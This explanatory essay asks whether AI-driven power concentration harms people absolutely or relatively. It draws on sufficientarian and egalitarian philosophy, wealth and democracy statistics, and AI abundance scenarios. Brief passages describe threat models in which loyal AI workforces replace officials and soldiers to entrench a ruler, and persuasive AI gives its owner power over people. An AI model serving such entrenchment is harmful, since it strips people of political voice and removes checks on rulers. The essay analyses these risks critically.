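# Is AI-Driven Power Concentration Harmful in Absolute or Relative Terms?

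## What power concentration means and two ways of judging its harm

Power concentration is a growing share of economic, political or military power in the hands of one actor or a small group. Artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power more than earlier technologies did, because whoever controls machines that do most human work would need much less labour and cooperation from other people. The same machines could also make most people richer than they are now. Whether those people would still be harmed depends on whether harm is judged in absolute or relative terms. Harm is absolute if it comes from having little, regardless of what others have, and relative if it comes from having less than others, even for someone who has a lot.

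Judging harm in absolute terms can lead to a different conclusion from judging it in relative terms. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size, and the weaker group has 1 unit of resources while the stronger has 3. AI then makes the economy grow enormously, leaving the weaker group with 100 units and the stronger with 30,000. The weaker group is now a hundred times richer. But the stronger group has 300 times as much as the weaker, up from 3 times, and the weaker group's share of their combined resources has fallen from a quarter to about a third of one per cent.

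Much depends on what the units are for. If they buy food, housing and medical care, and prices hold steady, members of the weaker group can buy far more than before, and the stronger group's 30,000 units don't reduce that amount. But if both groups spend everything they have on a contest with one winner, such as an election or a dispute over land, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, the weaker group goes from winning one contest in four to winning one in 301, despite its hundredfold gain. Power may work more like the food or more like the contest. The closer it is to the contest, the more it is a positional good, one whose absolute value to its holder depends on how much of it others have.

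### Power to do things and power over people

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. The definition is adapted from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship could carry out its will despite resistance. The word "including" makes the newer definition broader than Weber's, so it also covers a farmer who can irrigate a field or a laboratory that can cure a disease when nobody opposes them.

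*Extreme power concentration* (2026), a map of the field on the forum LessWrong, separates these two strands into power-to, the ability to produce an effect, and power-over, the ability to make other people do what they do not want to do. Everyone's power-to can grow at once, as it does when a country electrifies. But two parties who disagree about the same thing cannot both gain power over each other, because only one of them can prevail. In the example, the weaker group has gained a great deal of power-to but has very probably become more subject to the stronger group's power-over.

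The map also uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of the sources of social power into ideological, economic, military and political. Those who hold one kind can convert it into another, as when a businessman funds a politician, but the kinds stay surprisingly separate. For example, a powerful official at the FBI may struggle to become rich or famous. Power-to and power-over often differ in economic life, but they are nearly the same in military and political life, since armies and offices matter mainly for what they let one side do against the wishes of another. The weaker group's hundredfold gain therefore looks most like a gain if it is measured in money and least like one if it is measured in soldiers.

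In the LessWrong map, the other three kinds of power all tend to convert into political power, so a gap in wealth can become a gap in political power. Much of the later argument depends on two empirical questions: how readily wealth converts into political power, and whether law can stop it.

### The same, enough, or not too far behind

The political theorist Adrian Blau distinguishes three kinds of claim that people can make when they object to how a good is distributed. An equality claim is that everyone should have the same amount. A sufficiency claim is that everyone should have at least a fixed amount, whatever others have. A "relativarian" claim, Blau's term for a position between these two, is that everyone should have at least some stated fraction of what others have, such as half the average.

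Each form leads to a different judgment of the example. In the table, the fixed amount is 10 units and the stated fraction is half the average holding.

| Claim | Before: 1 and 3 | After: 100 and 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount for all | Unmet, with a gap of 2 | Unmet, with a gap of 29,900 |
| At least 10 units for all | Unmet, since both groups fall short | Met |
| At least half the average for all | Just met, since half the average is 1 | Unmet, since half the average is 7,525 |

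A sufficientarian who sets the threshold at 10 would say the society has corrected its main injustice, while someone who holds the relative claim would say it has committed a new one, even though nobody lost anything. Under the relative claim, the weaker group's threshold rose from 1 to 7,525 because the stronger group's holdings grew, and the weaker group gained too little to meet it.

Whether the society meets a sufficiency claim depends on the threshold. If the threshold is half a unit, the society met it before AI arrived, so the growth makes no difference. If it is 1,000 units, the society falls short both before and after AI. Having enough need not mean having a bare minimum, and Blau leaves the level open, so a sufficientarian about political influence could require a great deal of it. Equality claims, by contrast, specify how one holding must compare with another but not how large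 the holdings must be, so 1 unit each satisfies them as well as 100 each.

These forms are easily confused in ordinary speech. Having "enough" education for a fair chance of a job may mean being able to read and write, which is an absolute standard, or not lagging far behind other applicants, which is a relative one. The word "equally" is also ambiguous. To say that everyone equally should have a right to political power may mean that everyone should have some such right, that everyone should have the same right, or that everyone should have a right to the same power. A single institution can also meet different forms of claim in different respects. One person, one vote gives citizens equal votes, but where some have more voice than others, it secures at most a sufficient share of influence.

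Most real cases make it hard to tell which claim matters, because they combine inequality with deprivation. If one family has a palace and the next has no bread, an observer's anger could be a response to the gap, the hunger or both. The society of 100 and 30,000 is useful because it has the gap without the hunger, provided 100 units is enough.

### How AI could concentrate power

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a problem profile from a careers-advice non-profit, describes several routes by which AI could gather power into few hands. The most general is a fall in the value of labour. Pay for human work is about half of world output, or some $50 trillion a year. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, much of the money will go to the owners of capital, and ownership of capital is far more concentrated than the ability to work. Competition between AI companies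 would not prevent this. It may move the gains from AI laboratories to chip makers or to the businesses that use AI, but investors own all of these, as the LessWrong map, *Extreme power concentration*, points out. Workers would also lose leverage, because strikes put no pressure on employers who don't need the strikers. 80,000 Hours concedes that wages could instead rise for a time, if the tasks that only people can do became the bottleneck on growth.

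AI would also let small groups do work that used to require large ones. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone who depends on that many people has to persuade them that the work is good, or at least tolerable. Soldiers can refuse orders and officials can delay carrying them out, and both have made it hard to seize or abuse power. A workforce of AI systems could remove that check, especially for people with access to the best systems. Companies already use some of these systems internally without releasing them to the public.

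The last route is a self-reinforcing lead. If one developer's AI can do AI research, it can help build a better successor, which does the research faster still. A rival that starts the same process a few months later may fall further behind. This is the most speculative of the three routes, because nobody knows how strong the feedback will be. The case for concern does not depend on it, since automation alone would shift power from workers to owners even if many developers were evenly matched.

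Stead and Hobbs worry most about "extreme" power concentration, a term they reserve for scenarios with three components. An actor or small group must acquire the power through AI, use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and do so in a way that becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. More power in few hands does not meet this definition by itself.

Acquisition can come from unequal access to software or hardware, and the hardware market is already concentrated. By their figures, Nvidia had 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Power could still become concentrated even if access were wide. A developer could sell its systems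 to everyone and keep almost all the profit, and a government could combine the same AI its citizens use with a security apparatus they lack.

Disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic (concerning control over what people know and believe). Entrenchment would follow if the things that have historically removed or restrained rulers disappeared. Heads of state have depended on generals and senior officials, who could turn on them, and on ordinary people to work, fight and pay taxes. Rulers have also died, and rival powers have overtaken their countries. Loyal AI systems could replace the officials and workers, preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death, and keep a leading country ahead of its rivals.

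This framework places the harm at the second step, where someone exercises power against others. A reader who thinks people are wronged as soon as they live at another's mercy would place it at the first. The framework also doesn't specify how to measure disempowerment. The weaker group in the example can do far more than it used to, so it has gained power in absolute terms, but it has little hope of prevailing against the stronger group in anything.

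Power can become concentrated without anyone intending it. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes that grew out of exchanges with the researcher Nora Ammann, sorts scenarios by whether some actor deliberately tries to concentrate power or whether competition produces the result without a plan. A cabal that spends ten years undermining a democracy is acting on a plan, even though the process is slow. Companies that rush to release highly persuasive AI because their rivals are doing so could disempower most people within months without intending to. The notes attribute to Ammann the view that these scenarios all weaken existing checks on power: laws and elections, the spread of money and armed force among many hands, and the advantage that truth usually has over lies. Losing one check makes the others easier to remove.

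Several forces work against concentration. 80,000 Hours says AI research may yield no runaway lead, or a small one that rivals soon close. Commercial competition could give ordinary customers ever better systems and narrow the differences in ability between them. AI could make governments more transparent and make it easier to gather citizens' preferences directly. Voters and most of today's elite would lose out if a single group took control, so they share an interest in resisting it. Models that anyone can download also spread capability, although running them at scale still requires chips and data centres that few companies own. Whether these forces are strong enough depends largely on how fast change comes, since institutions that could adapt over decades may fail to adapt in a few years.

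### How power is distributed today

Power is already very unequal, but no one is close to controlling everything. 80,000 Hours put the combined fortunes of the three richest men at around $1 trillion. By 1 December 2026 the two richest together had more than that, with Elon Musk at $890 billion and Jeff Bezos at $377 billion, according to the Forbes estimates in Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) reported that Musk's fortune alone was above $1 trillion in October. These fortunes rise and fall with share prices, and they are only a loose guide to what their owners can make others do.

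The United States produces roughly 26 per cent of world output, the European Union 18 per cent and China 17 per cent, according to the polling company Gallup. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, and its share of output is now slightly above the quarter that 80,000 Hours gave as the most any country earns. Companies are much smaller. Amazon, which Fortune (2026) ranks as the largest by revenue, took in just over $700 billion in 2025, or about 0.6 per cent of a world output of $120 trillion. Even this figure overstates Amazon's share, because revenue includes money that a company passes on to its suppliers.

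Military spending is more concentrated than output. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts the world total for 2025 at $2,887 billion, of which the United States spent $954 billion (33 per cent) and China an estimated $336 billion (12 per cent). Russia was next at 6.6 per cent.

Political power has become more concentrated over the past decade. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that 74 per cent of the world's population, about 6 billion people, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025. About 2.2 billion lived in democracies, but only 0.6 billion of those lived in liberal ones, where courts and legislatures effectively check the government. In 2016, 3.9 billion people had democratic rights, according to Our World in Data. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall since then, so the size of the fall depends heavily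 on how one classifies India.

Trends in wealth and poverty are a real, if milder, version of the invented example, because the poorer half of humanity has gained while falling further behind the richest. The World Bank's *Poverty* overview estimates that the number of people living on less than $3 a day fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, although progress has now stalled. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that the richest 0.001 per cent, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorer half of humanity, and that their share of all wealth rose from almost 4 per cent in 1995 to over 6 per cent. Since the 1990s the fortunes of billionaires and of people with more than $100 million have grown by about 8 per cent a year, nearly twice the rate for the bottom half. At those rates, over thirty years the largest fortunes would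 grow tenfold and the wealth of the bottom half would grow to about three and a half times its starting level.

### Four views of the harm

Advanced AI could take that pattern much further. 80,000 Hours considers a future in which most people live better than the richest do today but have no say in how they are governed. Their prosperity would depend on the powerful choosing to allow it. 80,000 Hours finds this prospect only mildly reassuring, and notes that the judgement depends on the philosophical question of whether a political voice matters in itself or only as a protection against tyranny. People under a benevolent dictator who could guarantee their welfare forever would lack a great deal if it matters in itself, but nothing they needed if it is only a protection.

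There are four positions on what makes such concentration harmful. Sufficientarians hold that justice requires everyone to have enough, so they ask whether 100 units is enough, and for what. Egalitarians hold that inequality is objectionable in itself, whether in what people own or in their standing relative to one another, so they can object to a ratio of 300 to 1 even if the weaker group is comfortable. Those who see the harm as domination ask whether the stronger group could interfere with the weaker at will and with impunity, even if it never does. Others judge concentration by its effect on the long-run future, and ask whose values will shape that future and whether anyone will still be able to correct mistakes.

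## The sufficientarian view: what matters is that everyone has enough

Modern sufficientarianism starts with the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). Frankfurt argued that economic equality has no moral importance in itself, and that what matters is whether each person has enough. On this view, a family without bread next to a palace is disturbing because the family is hungry, and its hunger would be just as bad if the palace did not exist. The gap in money between a comfortable professional and a billionaire is far larger, yet it disturbs people much less.

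Frankfurt also described a case in which equality does harm. Ten people each need five units of some resource to survive, and only forty units exist. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Frankfurt added that people who focus on what others have tend to stop asking what they need for their own lives.

*Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer, 2021) quotes Frankfurt's definition of having enough money, which is that people are content with no more than they have, or that it would be reasonable for them to be content. If everyone had enough, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more ...". In the society where one group has 100 units and the other 30,000, Frankfurt's question is therefore whether a reasonable person could be content with 100.

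Frankfurt, however, was writing about money. People can be content with their income and still have good reason to be dissatisfied with how they are governed, so applying his view to power requires a further argument.

### Which claim makes AI fortunes harmless

The philosopher Paula Casal, in "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007), separated two claims that sufficientarians tend to make together. The positive thesis is that bringing people up to the threshold of having enough is especially important. The negative thesis is that inequalities above the threshold are irrelevant to justice. Liam Shields later proposed replacing the negative thesis with a shift thesis, which holds that our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough.

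To see how the theses differ, suppose the threshold is 10 units and a government can move 1,000 units from the stronger group to the weaker, leaving them with 29,000 and 1,100. The positive thesis doesn't settle whether it should, because both groups are already above 10, so an egalitarian can accept the thesis and still favour the transfer. Under the negative thesis, justice gives no reason to make the transfer. Under the shift thesis, the answer depends on how the reasons change at the threshold. They might become weaker but still favour the worse-off group, or they might disappear. As Timmer notes, the negative thesis is the version of the shift thesis in which no distributive rule applies above the threshold.

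A sufficientarian who thinks AI fortunes are no cause for concern therefore needs the negative thesis. The positive thesis is too weak to support that conclusion, and so is the shift thesis unless it is specified to include the negative thesis. They also need the factual premise that everyone is above the threshold and will stay there. How demanding that premise is depends on how many thresholds there are.

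### Several thresholds and no trading between them

The political theorists David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen accept the negative thesis but think that people must have enough of several things at once. *Freedom from Duress* (2015) argues that people have enough when they are free from duress in every central area of human life. In law, duress is pressure that makes someone less culpable for a crime. Axelsen and Nielsen use the word for significant pressure against succeeding in one of these central areas, if it would impede any normal person in the same situation. Their standard is about opportunity, so someone who turns down a real chance of an education is not wronged.

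The central areas include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedom. To show why these matter more than contentment, Axelsen and Nielsen imagine two societies whose citizens are equally contented. In one, everybody has good opportunities in all the central areas. In the other, many people are unhealthy, uneducated or treated with disrespect, but excellent facilities for counting blades of grass keep them just as contented. A theory that measures only contentment must rank the two societies equally. A population that AI kept entertained but that had no part in government would resemble the second society, because its people would be contented but lack political freedom.

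Each area has its own threshold, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Someone with wonderful friendships and almost no schooling does not have enough, because friendship doesn't provide what schooling does. Axelsen and Nielsen use this rule to answer a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin. Two people who both have plenty apply for a job, and the employer rejects one of them because of race. If having plenty means having enough, a sufficientarian seems unable to call this unjust. They answer that discrimination undermines the applicant's social standing and self-respect, so the applicant is below the threshold in that area, however rich they are.

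The amount that counts as enough also depends on the kind of good. For food or housing, a decent absolute level is enough, and someone in an adequate flat is not wronged by someone else's mansion. But for positional goods such as political influence, having enough can mean having an equal or almost equal share. Axelsen and Nielsen imagine a country that gives one class, the aristocracy, a second vote. Everyone else still has one vote, but it now has less influence on the result, and the law marks them as inferior citizens. They have lost something in absolute terms because their relative position got worse.

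On Axelsen and Nielsen's account, the rich people without a political voice in the future that 80,000 Hours considers do not have enough. They would be far above any plausible threshold if money were the only measure, but all of them are under duress because they lack that voice, and multiplying their incomes by ten would not change this. The negative thesis doesn't apply to them, because it covers only inequalities among people who have enough of everything central.

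Exactly how equal political influence must be remains open. Axelsen and Nielsen say that in positional areas others must not be "significantly" better off, which leaves some room for Political Sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough of a say.

The rule against trading creates a problem when a government cannot fix everything at once. Suppose it can either treat people who are ill or restore political standing to people who have lost it, and no common scale measures the two shortfalls. Critics object that the theory then gives no guidance. Axelsen and Nielsen accept that such comparisons are hard, but say that a theory that made them look easy would misdescribe the choice, since either option leaves somebody in an unjust position. Their reply describes the dilemma fairly but doesn't tell the government what to do. A state with a fixed budget for the AI transition would still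 have to choose between higher payments and stronger checks on power.

### The arithmetic of abundance

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a popular argument about AI based on the idea of having enough. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that anyone who isn't very rich when AI replaces human labour will be stuck in a "permanent underclass". Alexander replies that these readers will be fine even if a few oligarchs end up owning almost everything. He reasons that because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, the worst they could expect is to own a moon in one of the galaxies Amodei would own.

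Alexander made the argument more soberly in a January 2026 follow-up, *Open Thread 415*. If AI makes the economy 100 times larger, as the Industrial Revolution did over a longer period, $25,000 invested in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could depend on redistribution, and very little would be needed. After 100-fold growth, 1 per cent of all wealth would equal today's entire total, so redistributing that much would keep people as well off as they are now. After million-fold growth, which Alexander associates with settling the solar system, 0.0001 per cent would be enough. Americans now redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. Alexander expects future societies to redistribute the much smaller share needed, partly because many people who are getting rich from AI say they want to give money away.

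The same calculation applies to the two groups in the invented society. Their combined holdings grow to 30,100 units, so keeping the weaker group at its original 1 unit would take about 0.003 per cent of the total.

*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a similar abundance in more detail. The scenario, by the forecasting group that wrote "AI 2027", is a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly control AI development and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. In the meantime, AI systems as capable as the best human experts take over most office work. According to Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the US government pays every American a "citizen's dividend". Because the dividend is tied to the growing supply of computing power, it rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million by 2035. The AI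 Futures Project calculates that the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s.

These figures depend heavily on how much the economy grows. Suppose a worker has $25,000 in savings and a salary of $60,000, and AI takes the job. After 100-fold growth, the savings are worth $2.5 million, which at a 4 per cent return pays $100,000 a year, so the worker is better off. After tenfold growth, they are worth $250,000 and pay $10,000 a year, so the worker is much poorer than before.

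Alexander's benchmark, keeping people "as well off as today", also differs from a sufficientarian threshold. It may be plenty for a software engineer, but it would leave someone on $3 a day in severe poverty. Alexander acknowledges that the argument is for well-off readers and that poor people have the same interest as ever in becoming less poor. A sufficientarian would call for redistributing more than 1 per cent if bringing everyone up to the threshold required it. After 100-fold growth, though, a society could easily afford several times that share.

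AI may displace people in some occupations long before the economy has grown 100-fold, and Alexander concedes that this group could be very large and that its hardship could outlast its savings. Sufficientarians disagree about how much such a shortfall matters. Timmer distinguishes absolute priority, under which no gain to people above the threshold can outweigh a loss to people below it, from weighted priority, under which a very large gain can. Under absolute priority, later riches for people who already have enough could not justify leaving displaced workers destitute for ten years.

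The argument also assumes that property rights survive. *Dos Capital* lists unstated assumptions behind forecasts of extreme inequality after AI, including that societies will respect private property indefinitely and at any scale, and that people can still invest sensibly when machines far outthink them. A small shareholder who expects $2.5 million relies on both. *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) rejects the idea that today's company shares will one day buy moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about the future. Alexander also raises doubts in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where he considers that AI might kill everyone or change the world so completely that ordinary property relations stop meaning anything.

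Even if all these assumptions hold, the argument covers only material wealth. Alexander says readers need not join an AI company to avoid serfdom, because the main thing its employees have that others lack is stock, and anyone can buy shares in Google. But a small shareholding brings a share of the profits and almost no control over what the company's systems do. *Open Thread 415* treats control as a separate problem, calling coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny oligarchy "serious concerns" that have more to do with democracy, freedom, inequality and the meaning of life than with anyone's personal poverty. In Axelsen and Nielsen's terms, Alexander has argued that people will probably be above the thresholds for food, housing and medicine, but has left open whether they will be above the political one.

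### Why draw the line there?

Many critics think any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 10 units, moving someone from 9 to 10 is an urgent matter of justice, but moving them from 10 to 11 has nothing to do with justice, even though little in their life may change at exactly 10. This is also a practical problem, because whoever sets the threshold can decide in advance whether a concentration of wealth counts as harmful.

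Axelsen and Nielsen answer by setting the line at the point where pressure would no longer stop a normal person from succeeding. This is well above basic needs, so it is easier to believe that inequalities beyond it don't matter. The line is still vague, and they admit that people disagree about which areas of life are central. They suggest that societies could work from a cross-cultural list, such as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's, or decide by public deliberation, as the economist Amartya Sen proposes. Even very basic protections are hard to define precisely. In a comment in *AI 2040 Plan A*, a discussion of the scenario, a reader welcomes the scenario's admission that working out exactly what counts as torture or slavery may require help from superintelligent AI.

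Timmer replies that other theories are in the same position. The egalitarian philosopher John Rawls gave basic liberties absolute priority over equal opportunity, and equal opportunity priority over the distribution of resources. So he too treats some benefits as more urgent than others, whatever their size, and few people accuse him of making a fetish of it. Timmer concludes that a threshold can belong to the most plausible account of justice even if no fact about human nature fixes where it lies. This is a good defence of giving priority to some benefits, but it helps less with choosing a number, because Rawls ranks different kinds of good and doesn't have to find a cut-off within one of them.

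Public deliberation is probably the best available way to decide what counts as enough, but concentrated power threatens it. A small group that controls the government can set the official level of enough wherever it finds convenient. A sufficientarian who relies on deliberation therefore has a reason to secure the political threshold before the others.

### Inequality among people who have enough

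Casal's main objection is to the negative thesis. The philosopher Roger Crisp had defended that thesis with a case set in Beverly Hills, where some people are rich and others are super-rich. It seems absurd that justice would require helping the merely rich to catch up. Casal pointed out that the negative thesis also implies that the gap between the super-rich and people who have only just enough doesn't matter for justice, which is much harder to accept.

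Axelsen and Nielsen reply that people who find this second gap unjust are usually also picturing the effects of wealth in existing societies, where great wealth buys political influence, status and better access to education and health care, and poverty takes them away. If everyone were free from duress, those effects would be absent. The remaining gap would be the difference between owning a yacht and not owning one, or between a mansion and a decent flat, and they see no injustice in that. They concede that the effects of wealth on influence and status may be hard to remove. Where those effects persist, the poorer person still doesn't have enough, because of the lost influence or status rather than the gap in wealth itself.

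How reassuring this reply is about AI depends on what the fortunes consist of. A billion dollars' worth of data centres and robots can do the work of officials, campaigners or guards, so it gives its owner a means of control as well as wealth, whereas yachts worth the same amount give little hold over other people. Separating wealth from control by law would be harder for these fortunes than for most fortunes today. Until the law separates them, large AI fortunes are a likely source of duress under Axelsen and Nielsen's own theory.

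Even if the separation worked and wealth bought no influence, Casal and the defenders of the negative thesis would still disagree. Imagine that AI produces a windfall at nobody's expense, and a government can give it either to people with 30,000 units or to people with just enough. The negative thesis implies that neither choice is more just. Many people would find that hard to believe, especially when the recipients did little to create the wealth. The shift thesis avoids the problem by allowing a weaker reason to favour people with less. That makes it easier to defend, but a sufficientarian who adopts it in this form can no longer say that AI fortunes raise no question of justice once everyone has enough.

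### If more resources mean more years of life

The replies so far depend on the assumption that extra resources eventually stop mattering much to the person who has them. The epilogue of *AI 2040* prompted an argument that length of life is an exception, because extra resources never stop mattering much for it.

The epilogue and its supplement on space governance cover the period after 2040, when people can claim resources in other galaxies. Alexander says the team left this material out of the main text because it feared talk of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim and may sell it, so people who were rich before superintelligence can buy up other people's claims, but those who sell remain very rich by today's standards. The claims would also need protection across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*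 borrows the supplement's idea of enforcing property rights through a requirement on every probe sent out to colonise.

A critic of the epilogue argued in July 2026 that the stakes in such a division are lifespans, not luxuries. Ever-bigger mansions add less and less to their owner's life. But if medicine has defeated ageing, how long a mind can run ultimately depends on its supply of usable energy. At a steady rate of use, 1,000 galaxies would sustain a person about 1,000 times as long as one galaxy would. Under the epilogue's arrangement, most people would live about a thousandth as long as the richest because of how wealth happened to be distributed when advanced AI arrived. The critic would still prefer this future to nearly all the likely ones, and objects only to treating it as acceptable.

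If the argument is right, there may be no amount of resources that a person could reasonably be content with, because more resources would always allow a longer life. That is a problem for Frankfurt's definition of enough. But it does not make lifespan a positional good, because one galaxy supports the same number of years whether a neighbour owns one galaxy or a thousand. The neighbour's holdings matter only because they could have gone to someone else.

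The argument also doesn't show by itself that the resources should be shared out. Suppose one person has 1 galaxy and another has 1,000, and each galaxy supports one unit of life. The total is 1,001 units, and dividing the galaxies equally wouldn't change it, because years of life rise in direct proportion to resources. Anyone who prefers the equal division has to think that equality matters in itself, or that an extra year matters more to a person who will have fewer. According to the negative thesis, neither is true for people who already have enough.

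A sufficientarian can therefore answer that a life of billions of years is enough. Axelsen and Nielsen say that people are not under duress just because others' health is more perfectly enhanced, and the same could hold for very long lives. A billion years is ample time to succeed at anything central to human life. But they also say that an average lifespan of 55, the figure they give for Malawi, is clearly insufficient. For most of history, that would have been exceptionally long. If 55 years is too few now because people can live much longer, the threshold has risen with what is possible, and it could keep rising after AI. A sufficientarian who wants to stop the threshold from rising needs to explain why some length of life is enough even when a much longer one is available.

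The physics is speculative too. Accidents or a loss of interest in living might end lives long before the energy ran out, and the critic allows a small chance that superintelligence will find a way round the limit. The critic also cites more familiar evidence, that people in rich countries still die of poverty through homelessness, rationed medicines and untreated but treatable illnesses, even though those countries are vastly richer than they were 500 years ago. Sufficientarians can accept all of this. People who die for lack of treatment don't have enough, so the example supports a higher floor but doesn't count against the negative thesis.

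Finally, the critic worries about how people would behave before the division. If people expect their wealth when advanced AI arrives to fix their share forever, they have a strong reason to get as much as they can first, by taking reckless bets, cutting corners on safety and opposing any measure that delays their gains. Shares that nobody could sell would weaken that incentive. A sufficientarian has reason to want this too, since a reckless race to build advanced AI could leave everyone with far too little.

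## The egalitarian view: unequal power is itself the wrong

Egalitarians can object to a gap between people even when everyone has enough, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Some, such as Larry Temkin, object to unequal holdings because they think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Relational egalitarians object to unequal relations, like those between master and servant, and want no one to rule over or be subordinate to anyone else. In the society of 100 and 30,000, Temkin could object to the gap itself, while a relational egalitarian would first need to know how the two groups interact.

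### Unequal holdings and unequal relations

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a world in which nobody has crossed the Atlantic. Half of humanity has a well-being level of 100 and the other half 200, and neither half knows the other exists. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may prefer a world with everyone at 145, even though the average would be lower. Relational egalitarians don't have this reason to prefer it, since people who never affect each other cannot form a hierarchy.

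The best-known statement of the relational view is Elizabeth Anderson's essay "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999). Anderson was arguing against luck egalitarians, who, in Arneson's (1999) summary, want to remove the effects of bad luck so that the only remaining inequalities come from people's own choices or faults. Anderson thought the point of equality was a community whose members stand as equals. Samuel Scheffler, another relational egalitarian, calls this ideal a "society of equals".

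Anderson argues that people should have equal standing but need only enough resources to secure it, since she treats resources as a means to standing. People who are ill, illiterate or homeless find it hard to take part in public life as equals. Course notes from Pomona College give the example of health care, which society owes people because they need health to deal with one another as equals. Once people have enough for equal standing, a neighbour's second house does not make them inferior. But Anderson adds that how much income inequality is acceptable depends partly on how easily people can turn money into status or political influence. She would therefore have strong grounds to object to AI fortunes if their owners could easily convert them into either, and much weaker grounds if the law could prevent this.

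Niko Kolodny puts more weight on power itself. As Viehoff (2019) explains in *Power and Equality*, Kolodny thinks a society is presumptively unequal if some members have more power over others than those others have over them, unless the powerful are firmly disposed not to use that power and regard their restraint as something they owe. Unequal power also troubles Kolodny less if the weaker person can leave, as an employee usually can, or if the stronger person acts only as the weaker one's agent. Unequal political power is more serious because leaving a state is much harder than leaving a job.

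### From wealth to subordination

The philosopher Adam Lovett extends this concern to private fortunes and reaches a much stronger conclusion than Anderson. Lovett (2025), in *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, defends what he calls the Power View:

1. To have wealth is to control resources, and so to be able to pay people to do things.
2. Being able to pay people to do things is power over them, and richer people have more of it over poorer people than they face in return.
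3. Unequal power makes one person another's inferior, and every adult has a claim against subordination.
4. So every inequality of wealth between adults is objectionable, unless the poorer person has waived the claim.

Lovett offers two accounts of power under which owners' ability to pay others to do things would count as power over them. If power is the ability to affect what people do, Elon Musk has power over a stranger he could pay to be his bodyguard for a day, because most people will do things for money. If power is the ability to affect how well people's lives go, Bill Gates has power over a stranger whose life he could transform with a gift of a billion dollars.

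Lovett argues that a person can have power over someone without being able to make their life worse. This is a response to the objection that an offer of money gives no power over the recipient because it makes their life better. Suppose a patient will die without regular doses of a cure, and the doctor who invented it will supply it only if the patient becomes the doctor's servant. Withholding the cure would leave the patient no worse off than if the doctor had invented nothing, yet the doctor plainly has power over the patient.

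The case shows that an ability to benefit someone can subordinate them, but Lovett needs to show that every such ability does. The patient faces death and has nowhere else to go, while a comfortable person offered a day's work can turn it down and lose little.

If the argument succeeds, only complete equality of wealth would remove the problem entirely, because any gap gives the richer person more power, even the gap between a schoolteacher and a slightly poorer neighbour. Giving everyone a decent income would not be enough, since gaps would remain. Stopping the rich from buying political influence would not be enough either, because a billionaire who cannot donate or lobby can still hire people. Lovett does think that small asymmetries are less objectionable than large ones, so a ratio of 300 to 1 would be far more serious than the schoolteacher's advantage.

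It also makes no difference whether people are to blame for being poorer. Someone who was too lazy to help overthrow a dictator early on is still the dictator's subject. By the same reasoning, people who could have bought shares in AI companies but didn't would have as strong a complaint as people who never had the chance.

### Teachers, dictators and elected representatives

Lovett has to explain why many unequal relationships seem harmless. Teachers have power over their students and doctors over their patients, but adult students and patients have waived their claim against it. The waiver counts only if they gave it voluntarily and had decent alternatives, and they can withdraw it, as a boxer can step out of the ring. Children have a weaker claim because their ability to reason is less developed. Neither explanation covers the relationship between rich and poor adults. Most people have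 not waived their claim, because nobody asked them whether Jeff Bezos could have a fortune of $150 billion.

Elected representatives also have more power than ordinary citizens. Lovett finds this objectionable at first sight, but thinks elections largely mitigate it. People have less power if using it has serious consequences for them, and representatives who harm their voters lose office.

Lovett thinks people ruled by a benevolent dictator are still subordinate, even if the dictator governs better than they would govern themselves, protects their rights more reliably, and everyone knows it, so the good results don't remove the objection to the dictator's rule. People would also be subordinate if the owners of advanced AI kept them prosperous and safe but allowed them no say.

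Lovett extends the view to persuasion. Ordinary persuasion is usually harmless because people resist it well and can argue back. But someone who met a rhetorician able to talk them into anything would have reason to escape. No human is that persuasive, but the owner of a sufficiently persuasive AI system might have similar power.

Lovett's answer about representatives weakens the case for complete equality. If people have less power when they must give up more to use it, the same should hold for the rich. Strict labour laws or a steep tax on private hiring would make it expensive to use money to direct people, which would reduce the power a fortune gives without reducing the fortune. Lovett is right that a total ban on exchanging money for services would amount to expropriation, but a partial restriction could still remove much of the power.

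The answer about teachers also has an odd result. In a society where everyone has decent alternatives, people who accept a job from a billionaire may have validly consented to the billionaire's power as their employer, while people who refuse the job have not consented to any of the billionaire's power. It seems strange that people who follow the billionaire's orders should have less to complain about than people who refuse. Lovett could reply that consent to a job covers only the job, so both groups have the same complaint about the fortune itself. But for the people who refused, that complaint rests on an offer they were free to ignore.

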